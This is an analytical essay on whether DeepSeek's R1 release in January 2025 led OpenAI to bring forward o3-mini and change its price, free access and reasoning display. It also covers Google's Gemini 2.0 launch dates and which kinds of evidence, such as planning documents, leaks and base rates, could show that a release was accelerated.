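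The anonymous report should raise these estimates, because employees are more likely to talk of an earlier date if there was one. The size of the increase depends on how easily such a report could arise by mistake. If it was three times as likely to appear when OpenAI had recovered from a delay as when it had not, the 14% would become about 33%. These numbers are made up to illustrate how an on-time launch and a report of acceleration can both be good evidence without either settling the matter.

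If R1 did bring o3-mini forward, it was probably by a few days, or perhaps a week or two. Altman's update of 17 January would have been badly misleading if staff had then expected to launch in March. He can be loose about timing, but he would have had little to gain from a promise that would fail within two weeks. A problem could have come up after his post, for instance in the final tests or in finding enough computing power while OpenAI was also preparing Operator and deep research. But R1 came out only three days after the post, and the market shock came a week later, which left little time for a long delay to develop and for OpenAI then to reverse it.

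## The view that R1 changed prices and access, not dates

Even if OpenAI launched o3-mini on the day it had planned, R1 may have changed who got the model and on what terms. The newsletter Latent.Space took this view before the launch in *Why o3-mini had to be free* (2025), writing that people already expected o3-mini within a couple of weeks and that the surprise after R1 was Altman's announcement that free ChatGPT users would get it too. Supporters of this view can also point to o3-mini's price, the fuller display of its reasoning and OpenAI's return to open weights later that year.

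### Free access and usage limits

Before R1, only paying ChatGPT users could use OpenAI's reasoning models, and on 17 January Altman left open whether free users would get o3-mini. Indie Hackers' *OpenAI is about to drop o3-mini*, written soon afterwards, confirmed only that Plus subscribers would get the model. It also reported that Altman had told X users the message limits would be "real high".

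On 23 January, three days after R1 came out, Altman announced that free users would get o3-mini and Plus subscribers would get "tons" of it, in a post reproduced in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's 'o3-mini' is free for all users*. On Sunday 26 January, he said Plus subscribers would get 100 queries a day, according to BGR. Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out o3-mini AI model for free and paid ChatGPT users* (2025) reported that he also said Plus subscribers would soon get Operator, which OpenAI had just launched for Pro subscribers only.

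At the launch on 31 January, OpenAI gave Plus and Team users 150 messages a day, up from 50 with o1-mini, and gave Pro users unlimited access. Some accounts say 100, which is the number Altman had promised. OpenAI did not state a limit for free users, but TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to the DeepSeek buzz* guessed that they would get a handful of queries an hour.

The market shock came between the two announcements, so the extra 50 messages could be a response to it. But OpenAI had raised a usage limit quickly before, without pressure from DeepSeek. It launched o1-mini on 12 September 2024 with a limit of 50 messages a week, and five days later it raised the limit to 50 a day. Altman may also have named a cautious number on 26 January and raised it once OpenAI knew how much computing power it could spare.

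Altman announced free access to o3-mini four days before the market shock, so it cannot have been a response to the shock. Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* wrote that DeepSeek's app drew attention partly because it was free and that OpenAI made o3-mini free "in response". That is doubtful, because the rush to download the app came after Altman's post. If he was responding to DeepSeek, he was responding to R1 itself or to its free availability on DeepSeek's website. Google was also offering a free reasoning model by then, so DeepSeek was not the only rival undercutting OpenAI.

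### The price of o3-mini

OpenAI charged developers $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, 63% less than for o1-mini and about twice the price of R1. In *OpenAI o3-mini, now available in LLM*, Willison (2025) describes having the model summarise a long online discussion on launch day. The job used 18,936 input tokens and 2,905 output tokens and cost 3.4 cents. The table shows what the same number of tokens would have cost with other models.

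| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of Willison's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 | 45.8 cents |
| o1-mini | $3.00 | $12.00 | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | 7.6 cents |
| o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | 3.4 cents |
| R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | 1.7 cents |

Reasoning models vary in how many tokens they write before answering, and OpenAI charges for those tokens as output even though users cannot see them. R1 might therefore have cost either more or less than half as much as o3-mini for a given task.

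OpenAI reported that o3-mini at its medium setting matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science, but *Reasoning in High Gear* noted that it did much worse on general knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3-mini scored 13.8% even at its highest setting, while o1 scored 47%. Developers who mainly wanted technical reasoning could now buy it from OpenAI for about twice DeepSeek's price instead of 27 times, but only if they were in the higher usage tiers, which Willison pointed out meant having spent at least $100 on OpenAI's developer service.

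OpenAI had good reason to set a low price for o3-mini after 20 January. DeepSeek claimed that two of the six small models it released with R1 performed as well as o1-mini, and anyone could download them. Latent.Space argued that R1 put even more pressure on the price of small reasoning models than on large ones. OpenAI may have had R1's price in mind. Its half-price rate for large jobs that could wait brought o3-mini to $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.20 per million output tokens, almost exactly what DeepSeek charged for R1, though this may be a coincidence.

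But OpenAI was already promoting o3-mini as a cheap model in December. Willison noted at the time that its staff showed a chart at the preview comparing the estimated costs of o3-mini and o1-mini. Enterprise AI World's *Final Day of the 12 Days of OpenAI* reported that the model performed better than o1 "at a fraction of the cost". OpenAI had not published a price by then, so nobody outside the company can say whether it later lowered the price it had planned.

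OpenAI also cuts prices when no new rival has appeared. In June 2025 it cut the price of o3 by 80%, and a member of its staff credited engineering work that made the model cheaper to run, according to Willison (2025). A price cut is therefore weak evidence of DeepSeek's influence unless it can be compared with an earlier planned price.

### Visible reasoning

The case for R1's influence is stronger on the display of reasoning, because OpenAI had hidden the chain of thought since September and then partly reversed that policy. When OpenAI executives answered questions on Reddit on 31 January, Weil wrote that showing all of it "leads to competitive distillation", meaning that rivals would train their own models on the text. He added that people, or at least power users, wanted to see it and that OpenAI would find a balance.

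OpenAI made the change within a week. *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) reported on 7 February that free and paying users could now read a more detailed account of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text. A further processing step simplified complicated passages, removed anything OpenAI considered unsafe and translated the result into the user's language. An OpenAI representative said the company hid the raw text because it was hard to understand, but Weil had given a commercial reason a few days earlier. R1's users could read the raw text, so OpenAI copied only part of what DeepSeek offered.

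If OpenAI had planned the fuller display before R1, it would probably have included it in its 31 January launch. Instead, executives promised that day to work something out. Staff may already have been experimenting with better summaries, but R1 very likely persuaded the company to release one when it did.

Altman's explanation of DeepSeek's success fits this view. On The Times Tech Podcast, released on 11 February, he said that DeepSeek "did some nice work". KrASIA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman weighs in on DeepSeek, says it did "nice work"* reported that he thought users had liked seeing the chain of thought, but that he did not consider it a research breakthrough. A month later, he told Stratechery that free access was a second reason for DeepSeek's success. He had an interest in playing down the research, since a rival with a better-presented product is less alarming than one with better science.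 But OpenAI's actions were consistent with his explanation. Within three weeks of R1's release, it had made a reasoning model free and shown more of that model's reasoning.

He also said on the podcast that OpenAI had expected serious competitors at some point but didn't know when they would arrive. That suggests the company had no response to R1 ready, even though DeepSeek had shown R1-Lite in November. Any change it made in the following days was either improvised or already planned.

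Altman was much less definite about dates than about access. In the Reddit session, four days after he had promised to "pull up some releases", he said that the full o3 model would arrive in "more than a few weeks" but less than a few months, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. If he had decided to release o3 earlier than planned, he did not say so there.

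### Open weights

OpenAI took much longer to respond to DeepSeek's openness. On Reddit, Altman wrote that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) included this qualification, but people often omit it when they quote him. In the March interview with Stratechery, he agreed that OpenAI should make models freely available but said he had no launch to announce.

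On 31 March 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model within several months, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. The company released open-weight models in August 2025, a little over six months after R1.

DeepSeek was probably not the only cause. Goldman (2025) interviewed industry insiders for *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day as its $300 billion flex*, and they mostly pointed to customers. For example, a bank may want to keep its data on its own computers, and a manufacturer may need a model inside factory equipment with no internet connection. OpenAI could not serve either with models that ran only in the cloud. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the software company Databricks, did not see OpenAI's decision to release an open model as a big reaction to DeepSeek. He thought OpenAI also wanted to win influence back from Meta, whose Llama models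 were the best-known open models in the West.

Rao and the other analyst Goldman quoted were outsiders, so they could explain why an open model made sense for OpenAI but not when its managers decided on one. The reasons they gave all existed before January 2025, yet OpenAI had not published an open language model for more than five years. R1 is a good explanation of why Altman raised the subject in January, but customer demand may better explain why OpenAI followed through.

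Nobody can measure whether OpenAI released these models early, because it had announced no plan for them before R1. It may not have had one, in which case R1 helped cause the release rather than change its date.

### What OpenAI had planned for free users

The claim that R1 changed access depends heavily on free use of o3-mini. But OpenAI cannot have got the idea of a free reasoning model from R1, which came out four months after OpenAI launched o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. At that launch, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it was planning to bring o1-mini to all free users, though Android Authority noted at the time that the company gave no timeline.

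However, OpenAI had not carried out the plan by 20 January. By its own account, o3-mini was the first reasoning model it offered to free users. There are two plausible explanations. OpenAI may have been waiting for a model cheap enough to serve to everyone, in which case free users would have got o3-mini at the end of January anyway. Or the plan may have had no date and little urgency until DeepSeek offered a comparable model for free.

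Altman's posts slightly favour the second history. He did not mention free users on 17 January, and six days later he called their access "big news". If he had already decided to include them, he passed up an obvious chance to say so. But companies sometimes hold back good news to get attention twice, and OpenAI may still have been working out whether it had enough computing capacity. Without an internal document or a witness from the week before R1, we can say only that OpenAI intended to give free users access eventually and that R1 probably made it do so sooner.

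### How wider access can look like an earlier release

If R1 did speed up free access, it changed the release date for some users. Suppose that without R1, OpenAI would have released o3-mini to subscribers on 31 January and to free users on 31 March. With R1, both groups got it on 31 January. Free users would then have got it 59 days earlier, but the model's launch date would be the same in both cases.

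Wider access is easy to mistake for an earlier launch. A person without a subscription who opened ChatGPT on 31 January found a reasoning model there for the first time, four days after DeepSeek had dominated the news. TechRadar's headline described OpenAI as responding to DeepSeek by launching o3-mini "for all users". Giving all users access may well have been a response, but the launch itself had been due for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* was more careful, stating only that one event came after the other.

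The same confusion could explain the anonymous claim that OpenAI moved up the release of o3-mini. An employee who heard in late January that free users would get the model sooner than planned could honestly have told a reporter that the release had moved up. Nothing confirms that this happened.

OpenAI's decision mattered less to free users than it might have a month earlier, because they could already use R1, and Thurrott noted that Microsoft had put o1 into its Copilot assistant at no charge. Few free users seem to have made much use of OpenAI's offer. In August 2025, after launching GPT-5 and more than six months after launching o3-mini, Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, a figure Willison recorded in *481 posts tagged "openai"*. Before GPT-5, free users had to choose the "Reason" button themselves.

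## What would count as evidence of acceleration

R1 sped up a launch if the company released the model earlier than it would have without R1. The actual release date is public, but people can only estimate when the model would have come out if R1 had never appeared.

### An earlier date and three weaker claims

Neither the public target nor the internal schedule can replace the counterfactual date, when the model would have come out without a rival's success. Suppose a company has announced a model for 31 January, its staff are privately working to 7 February, and a testing problem would have delayed it until 20 February. If a rival's success makes managers release it on 31 January anyway, it meets the public target but comes out 20 days earlier than it otherwise would have. If they release it on 14 February, it is two weeks late by the public target but still six days earlier than the counterfactual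 date.

Both dates must also refer to the same stage of release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight releases, recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when the weights are published, and when a given kind of user can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model and opened hosted access to it on 16 July 2026, but published the weights eleven days later.

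People often defend the claim of acceleration with evidence for a weaker claim, such as that staff worked harder. Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025 called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Extra effort of this kind can bring a launch forward, but it can also go into making the product better by the same date.

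Another is that R1 made a delay less likely. Suppose the chance that o3-mini would slip was 40% before R1 and 10% afterwards. R1 would have improved OpenAI's odds of launching on time, but there would still be a 60% chance that the model would have come out that day without R1. R1 would have changed the actual date only if the delay would otherwise have happened.

The weakest claim is that the company or the press presented the launch as an answer to DeepSeek. A company can do this even if it had scheduled the launch months earlier.

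### The evidence, from strongest to weakest

The best evidence would be a planning document for o3-mini that OpenAI's staff wrote before 20 January 2025, such as a launch calendar or meeting minutes, with a release date in it. Its writers could not have been reacting to R1 and would not have been writing for the public. A later version with an earlier date, and a message explaining the change, would be nearly conclusive. Without the message, the new date might only mean that a test had gone well. Staff also plan optimistically, so a planned date of 10 February would not prove that the model would have been ready by then. No such document has become public.

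Launch bookings with partners are the next best evidence, because partners keep their own records and a change of date costs them money. *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, 2004) notes that partners often schedule their own work around the date a company has given them. In AI, these partners include chipmakers. Western chipmakers usually receive a new model's weights before launch so that they can tune their hardware to it, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026). DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks with V4, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. If a partner had booked engineers for 10 February and the AI company called on 28 January to ask for them that week, that would be strong evidence of acceleration.

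The dates when testers got access are just as hard to revise afterwards, but they show only that a working model existed by a certain day. The company therefore could not have built it in response to a later event, but the dates do not show when it meant to launch the model. OpenAI had given testers o3-mini before R1 appeared, which is consistent with a launch planned for either January or March.

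A named insider's account of the original release date addresses the question directly, but it relies on memory. Altman told Stratechery that he thought OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT "shortly after Thanksgiving", which fell six days before the launch on 30 November 2022. Turley recalled a ten-day deadline, which would put the decision before the holiday. A discrepancy of a few days hardly matters to the history of ChatGPT, but it would matter for o3-mini, because R1 may have moved that release by only a few days.

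Insiders also have more reason to reveal the original date when a product is delayed than when an unannounced launch is brought forward. A company that delays a product tends to say what it had planned because people are waiting for an explanation, whereas nobody is waiting for a launch that was never announced. The lack of a named insider describing an original plan for o3-mini is therefore only slight evidence that there wasn't one.

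Anonymous reports are weaker evidence, mainly because readers cannot tell how the source knew. A useful one includes the old and new release dates and when the date changed, so that others can check it against the record.

Prediction markets can also reflect inside knowledge. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quoted a WIRED report that OpenAI had dismissed someone for using confidential information on betting sites such as Polymarket. Gizmodo reported that an analysis of trading data had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 new accounts opened and bet $309,486 on the date. Such bets can reveal when a launch is coming but rarely whether its date has moved, because people who profit from a secret date have no need to bet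 until they are sure of it.

A release soon after R1 is the weakest evidence of acceleration, because leading laboratories release models so often. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used benchmark results to measure the typical time between advances at eight of them, including DeepSeek, and found medians of about 2.6 to 4.8 months. OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1. If the seven laboratories other than DeepSeek advance independently, each at a steady pace within that range, the chance that at least one does so in any given 11 days is between 43% and 65%. Over 30 days the chance is at least 80%, so a notable release within a month of R1 was very likely even if R1 had no influence.

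Observers still draw conclusions from how close together releases are. The Next Web wrote that DeepSeek's release of V4 about a year after R1 was "deliberate", but the gap was 15 months. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3, some commentators suggested that American labs hold back finished models until a competitor releases one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) says the sequence is consistent with that strategy but that "no public evidence confirms it".

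### What an on-time launch can prove

Meeting a public launch target is somewhat better evidence of acceleration than launching soon after R1. As a made-up example, suppose a company meets its public target half the time when no rival is pressuring it and 90% of the time when one is. If an observer puts the chance of pressure at 50% before the launch, an on-time launch should raise that estimate to about 64%.

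Imagine 200 such launches, 100 with pressure and 100 without. Of the launches with pressure, 90 are on time, and of those without, 50 are. That makes 140 on-time launches, and the company was under pressure in 90 of them:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 64%

An on-time launch therefore raises the probability of pressure only from 50% to about 64%.

The probability that the launch was pulled forward is lower still. If pressure never makes a launch late, about 50 of the 90 on-time launches with pressure would have been on time without it. Pressure made the other 40 earlier, which is 29% of all 140 on-time launches.

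Both figures depend heavily on how often the company meets its targets when it is not under pressure. Only that rate changes in the table; the even starting odds and the 90% rate under pressure stay the same. The last column is for an observer who already knows the company was under pressure.

| Targets met without pressure | Chance of pressure, given an on-time launch | Chance that pressure made the launch earlier | The same chance if pressure is certain |
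|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 64% | 78% |
| 50% | 64% | 29% | 44% |
| 80% | 53% | 6% | 11% |

For OpenAI at the end of January 2025, the last column is the most relevant, since Altman had publicly promised to speed up some releases. The figures are not estimates for o3-mini. In the middle row, pressure makes four out of five launches that would have been late happen on time, compared with an even chance in the earlier o3-mini calculation. The table also leaves out release dates that moved by only a few days within a loosely worded target.

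### OpenAI's record of delays

If a company has a long history of missing release dates, outsiders have more reason to suspect that something unusual led to an on-time launch. OpenAI has missed several dates, for different reasons.

GPT-4's delay is the best documented. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023, at least six weeks after the January launch that Altman recalled planning. January was an internal date, so OpenAI broke no public promise. Unexpected demand for ChatGPT also kept overloading the company's servers. Some of the wait was deliberate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly because it feared that releasing the model would encourage a race.

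According to the same report, OpenAI tried to estimate a counterfactual before the launch by asking expert forecasters how changes to its timing, publicity or commercial terms would affect the pace of the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow it. If someone had asked forecasters on 19 January 2025 when o3-mini would come out, and asked again a week later, the change in their answers would be better evidence than most of what people have since written about the episode.

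In June 2024, OpenAI delayed Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking with ChatGPT. It had planned to give a small group of subscribers access late that month, but around 25 June, days before the deadline, it said it needed "one more month to reach our bar to launch" (9to5Google, 2024).

OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model slipped twice. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quoted Altman's announcement on a Friday in July that OpenAI had planned to launch it the following week but needed more time for safety tests. He gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), and the model came out in early August, about three weeks late. This weakens any argument that o3-mini must have been safe from delay because Altman confirmed it two weeks ahead. But OpenAI had a special reason for caution in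 July, because it could not withdraw an open model after releasing it, as Aidan Clark, one of its research leaders, pointed out. It could have taken o3-mini offline at any time.

OpenAI has continued to hold models back. In August 2026 it paused parts of its work on Astra over cybersecurity concerns but said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

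These cases show that OpenAI's dates can slip at a late stage and by several weeks, but not how often they do. Working that out would require a list of every date the company has announced, including the ones it met, which attract little attention. The nearest substitute is data on other technology firms. Wu and colleagues surveyed heads of marketing at computer hardware, software and telecommunications companies about the latest product each had announced in advance. Of 113 products, about 70% came out late, by 9.3 weeks on average. The study also cites earlier work in which 47% of 123 important software products were more than three months late.

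A 30% chance of launching on time is too pessimistic for OpenAI in January 2025. It would put o3-mini near the top row of the table, where pressure accounts for most on-time launches. Altman had already declared o3-mini final, while many products in the survey were probably much further from completion when their makers announced them. Wu and colleagues also found that dominant firms and firms with powerful partners tended to have shorter delays, though the statistical evidence for both was weak. OpenAI was the market leader and had Microsoft as its main partner.

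However, they also found that products announced to answer or forestall a competitor were later than others. Managers may announce such a product when work on it has barely begun, or lose interest in the deadline once the threat has passed. A company's promise in reply to a rival, such as Altman's on 27 January, therefore deserves less trust than an ordinary launch date.

The survey cannot measure acceleration because respondents reported how many weeks late a product was, and the analysis counted early launches as on time.

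### GPT-5.2: a nearby date, moved slightly

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 is the closest parallel to the o3-mini dispute. Google had released Gemini 3 in November, and Altman declared the code red on 1 December. Days later, Tom Warren of The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but had moved the release forward under pressure from competitors and was now aiming for 9 December. Okemwa (2025) quoted the report in *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* and warned that such dates can change suddenly. OpenAI launched the model on 11 December.

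OpenAI executives told reporters that it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3 because they had been working on it for "many months", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped OpenAI to release the model but was not the reason it was coming out that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that business customers had been testing the model for "several weeks", which meant that OpenAI had completed it before the code red.

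The knowledge cutoffs of GPT-5.2 and its predecessor, GPT-5.1, support OpenAI's account of how long the work took. GPT-5.2 has a cutoff of 31 August 2025, while GPT-5.1 has a cutoff of September 2024 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.2*). OpenAI had evidently gathered new training data well before Gemini 3 came out.

But none of this contradicts Warren. A company can finish a model in November, plan to launch it just before Christmas and then launch it on 11 December instead. Simo denied only that the code red determined the week of the launch. Warren attributed the change to competitors. Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks before Altman wrote his memo, and it was already out three weeks before the launch, when testers may have been starting work.

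The leak missed the new date by only two days, which suggests that Warren's source knew OpenAI's plans. The old date was only "later in December", so the release could have moved forward by at most 20 days, and probably less, since few companies want to launch a major product between Christmas and New Year. OpenAI most likely moved a finished model forward by one or two weeks, but the only evidence for the old date is anonymous testimony.

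Traders added little to this evidence. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December, and that four of them made more than $13,000 between them. They may have had inside information, or they may have read The Verge, which had already reported that the launch was planned for the 9th.

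### R2: a precise old date and no launch

In late February 2025, Reuters similarly reported that DeepSeek itself was speeding up the launch of R2, the successor to R1. Three people familiar with the company said so, and two of them said it had planned to release R2 in early May but now wanted it out as early as possible, according to Dawn's *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025). This was better evidence than anyone has produced for o3-mini, because it came from several sources and included an original target date that outsiders could check.

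DeepSeek never released a model called R2. The release list on its developer site (DeepSeek, 2026), which runs to 13 November 2026, includes an updated R1 on 28 May 2025, several versions of V3 later that year and a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. If the May update was what remained of R2, it came about three weeks later than originally planned, but if V4 was the true successor, it came nearly a year late. V4 can answer with or without extended reasoning, so DeepSeek may no longer have needed a separate line of reasoning models.

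*DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) summarised an August 2025 Financial Times report on why R2 had missed its May launch. Three people familiar with the matter said the main reason was that DeepSeek had tried to train the model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. Government officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's technology, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* later judged that the effort to show that Chinese chips worked had probably led to a failed training run, which delayed V4 by months.

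The two anonymously sourced reports agree that DeepSeek had been aiming for May, which makes it likelier that the plan was real, although the same people may have spoken to both news organisations. Either way, the sources in February were probably right about what DeepSeek wanted but unable to know what its engineers could deliver. DeepSeek has since asked readers to rely only on its official accounts, but it did not publish a schedule for R2 that would have corrected the reports.

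A leaked plan is stronger evidence the closer it is to launch. Warren's source described a finished model a few days from launch, while the R2 sources described an ambition for a model DeepSeek had yet to complete. The anonymous claim about o3-mini appeared on launch day, when the model was final and the new date certain, so it could not turn out as the R2 story did. But it does not give the old date, which makes it weaker than the other two reports on that point.

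### Measuring haste across many launches

We can't observe what would have happened in January 2025 without R1. Researchers who study haste usually deal with this kind of problem by comparing many projects. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) does this for structural biology, where scientists race to be the first to publish the shape of a protein. A public database records when teams make progress on each structure and includes quality scores for the results. Hill and Stein estimated how promising each project looked in advance. Scientists finished the most promising projects more than two months faster than the least promising, and the results were about 0.7 standard deviations worse.

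Important proteins might also be harder to work on, which would explain the lower quality without any race. Hill and Stein therefore looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to map as many structures as possible and cared less about being first. The link between a project's promise and poor quality was weaker among these groups, as one would expect if competition was the cause. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition researchers believed they faced. Those who expected more competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

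An equivalent study of AI companies would need internal start and finish dates, which the companies rarely publish, and, for comparison, a leading laboratory that did not mind coming second. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) came closest. It studied 66,935 models that developers had adapted from popular open models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Adapted models got about 3% fewer "likes" for each month they came out after the original, and those released in crowded weeks also got fewer. This gives developers a small reason to hurry, but also a reason to avoid the weeks right after a famous release. The study measured popularity, so it cannot show that any developer changed a release date.

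Economic theory can supply a counterfactual without release dates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and finds that they develop faster than they would under a common rule. The result depends on assumptions, including that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research. It concerns the overall pace of development, so it cannot show whether a laboratory would have held a finished model for another week. The paper's analysis also implies that open source slows laboratories down to the pace they would choose together. Real open releases fall short of the idealized open source in the analysis, but the result is a reason not to assume that an open model such as R1 must speed up its rivals.

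A simpler method comes from finance. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) tested whether firms launch investment strategies just after the strategies have performed unusually well. For each of 1,726 strategies, it compared results before the real launch date with results before randomly chosen dates. Results were slightly worse before the real launches, which ruled this out.

Someone could count how many models rivals launched in the two weeks after each major AI release since 2023, then repeat the count for thousands of random dates. If launches clustered after rivals' releases far more than after random dates, companies probably react to one another. A shared cause, such as a developer conference or a new generation of chips, could also explain the clustering. Because R1 is a single event, even a strong pattern would only make it more plausible that OpenAI hurried o3-mini.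 It wouldn't show when the model would otherwise have come out.

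## Google's Gemini 2.0 releases against Google's own dates

Like OpenAI, Google had announced a target before DeepSeek released R1. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December 2024. The same day, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models, wrote in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* that general availability would "follow in January, along with more model sizes" (Hassabis, 2024). R1 came out 40 days later, with 11 days of January left.

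### The January target

Google met the target for app users but missed it by five days for developers. On 30 January it made 2.0 Flash the standard model in the Gemini app, according to Google's *Release Notes*, the app's public log of changes. Android Authority's *Gemini 2.0 Flash is finally ready for prime time* (2025) reported that Google had also dropped the model's "experimental" label. The model became generally available to developers on 5 February.

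The developer date is the fairer test because Hassabis made his promise directly after explaining how developers could get the experimental model. For Google's own products, he said only that Gemini 2.0 would reach more of them "early next year".

The promise of "more model sizes" is harder to check, because he did not say which sizes he meant or whether an experimental version would count.

| Launch | Date in 2025 | Measured against 31 January |
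|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash, standard model in the app | 30 January | 1 day early |
| 2.0 Flash, general availability | 5 February | 5 days late |
| 2.0 Flash-Lite, public preview | 5 February | 5 days late |
| 2.0 Pro, experimental | 5 February | 5 days late |
| 2.0 Flash-Lite, general availability | 25 February | 25 days late |

The 2.0 Flash that developers got in February also did less than the version Google had shown in December, which selected partners could already use to generate images and speech. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) told developers in *Gemini 2.0* that it would produce only text at first and that image and audio output would follow "in the coming months". Google may have released the text-only version quickly because of DeepSeek, but it had already missed its own deadline, which was reason enough not to wait for image and audio output.

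Google missed its published deadline for the developer launch at the end of the week in which Nvidia's shares collapsed. A company hurrying to answer R1 would have had a strong motive to meet that deadline, so the delay counts against the idea that R1 sped up the launch, unless Google was already more than five days behind schedule before R1 came out.

### The release note Google withdrew

On 30 January, Google published a release note for the Gemini app that was dated 28 January and listed two models, 2.0 Flash and an experimental 2.0 Pro. Google soon replaced it with a note dated 30 January that left out Pro (Li, 2025). A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that an "outdated release note" had gone up by mistake (AIN, 2025). TestingCatalog's *Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental model disappears from changelogs* also cited mentions of Pro in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out models, and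 concluded that Pro had been due to launch on 28 January.

If that is right, Flash reached the app two days behind the internal schedule and Pro came out eight days behind. Nobody outside Google knows when its staff wrote the note. If they chose 28 January before R1 came out, Google was already planning to meet its target from December three days early, without pressure from R1 or the market shock. If they chose the date afterwards, Google may have tried to hurry and found that Pro was not ready. Pro might still have come out earlier than Google first intended, but no report gives an earlier plan with a later date.

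TestingCatalog relayed two guesses about the delay: that Google had run into technical problems, or that it was holding Pro back to draw attention away from the o3-mini launch. But Google released Pro five days after o3-mini, too late to do that.

Google cannot have built 2.0 Pro in response to R1. From 17 December, paying users of the Gemini app could try 2.0 Experimental Advanced, which many people assumed was an early version of Pro. According to Li, Google briefly confirmed this in the withdrawn note. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick described the February model as an "experimental update".

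### Flash Thinking and the day after R1

Google's reasoning model, Flash Thinking, was a separate project, first released on 19 December 2024 and updated on 21 January, one day after R1. *Updated Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model now available* (Li, 2025) reports that the new version accepted one million tokens of input instead of 32,000, could run code, and gave fewer answers that contradicted its reasoning. This version scored slightly below R1 on the 2024 AIME (73.3%) and slightly above it on GPQA Diamond (74.2%).

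Google could not have made these improvements in response to R1, because it had less than three days, even allowing for the time difference between China and California. The longer input and code execution probably took less work than the higher scores, because the underlying 2.0 Flash model already offered both, but engineers still had to make them work with Flash Thinking.

However, Google could have decided on 20 January to release a model that was already finished. Neither Hassabis nor Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, mentioned DeepSeek in the remarks Li quoted. Hassabis praised the "super fast progress" since December and Pichai promised "more to come", but these remarks are too general to show whether DeepSeek influenced the release.

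Google was also releasing experimental models so often that the timing could easily be a coincidence. It released five between 14 November and 19 December. Over the 68 days before the Flash Thinking update, that is about one every two weeks, so the chance of a release in any given two-day period was roughly one in seven. One of the five, which Google dates to 21 November, also came a day after a DeepSeek launch, that of R1-Lite. The Flash Thinking update was not unusually quick either. It came 33 days after the first version, whereas in August 2024 Google released two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro 26 days apart.

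Google had started on a reasoning model before R1-Lite. Bloomberg's *Google Is Working on Reasoning AI, Chasing OpenAI's Efforts* (2024) reported on 2 October, seven weeks before R1-Lite, that several Google teams had been making progress on software similar to OpenAI's o1. The report relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, but Google's release of such a model in December supports it.

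The step that R1 is most likely to have affected came on 5 February, when Google opened Flash Thinking to all Gemini app users. Until then, it was available only through AI Studio and Google's developer service. DeepSeek's app had just shown that large numbers of people would use a free model that displayed its reasoning, and Flash Thinking was the same kind of model. On the same day, Google limited 2.0 Pro to subscribers.

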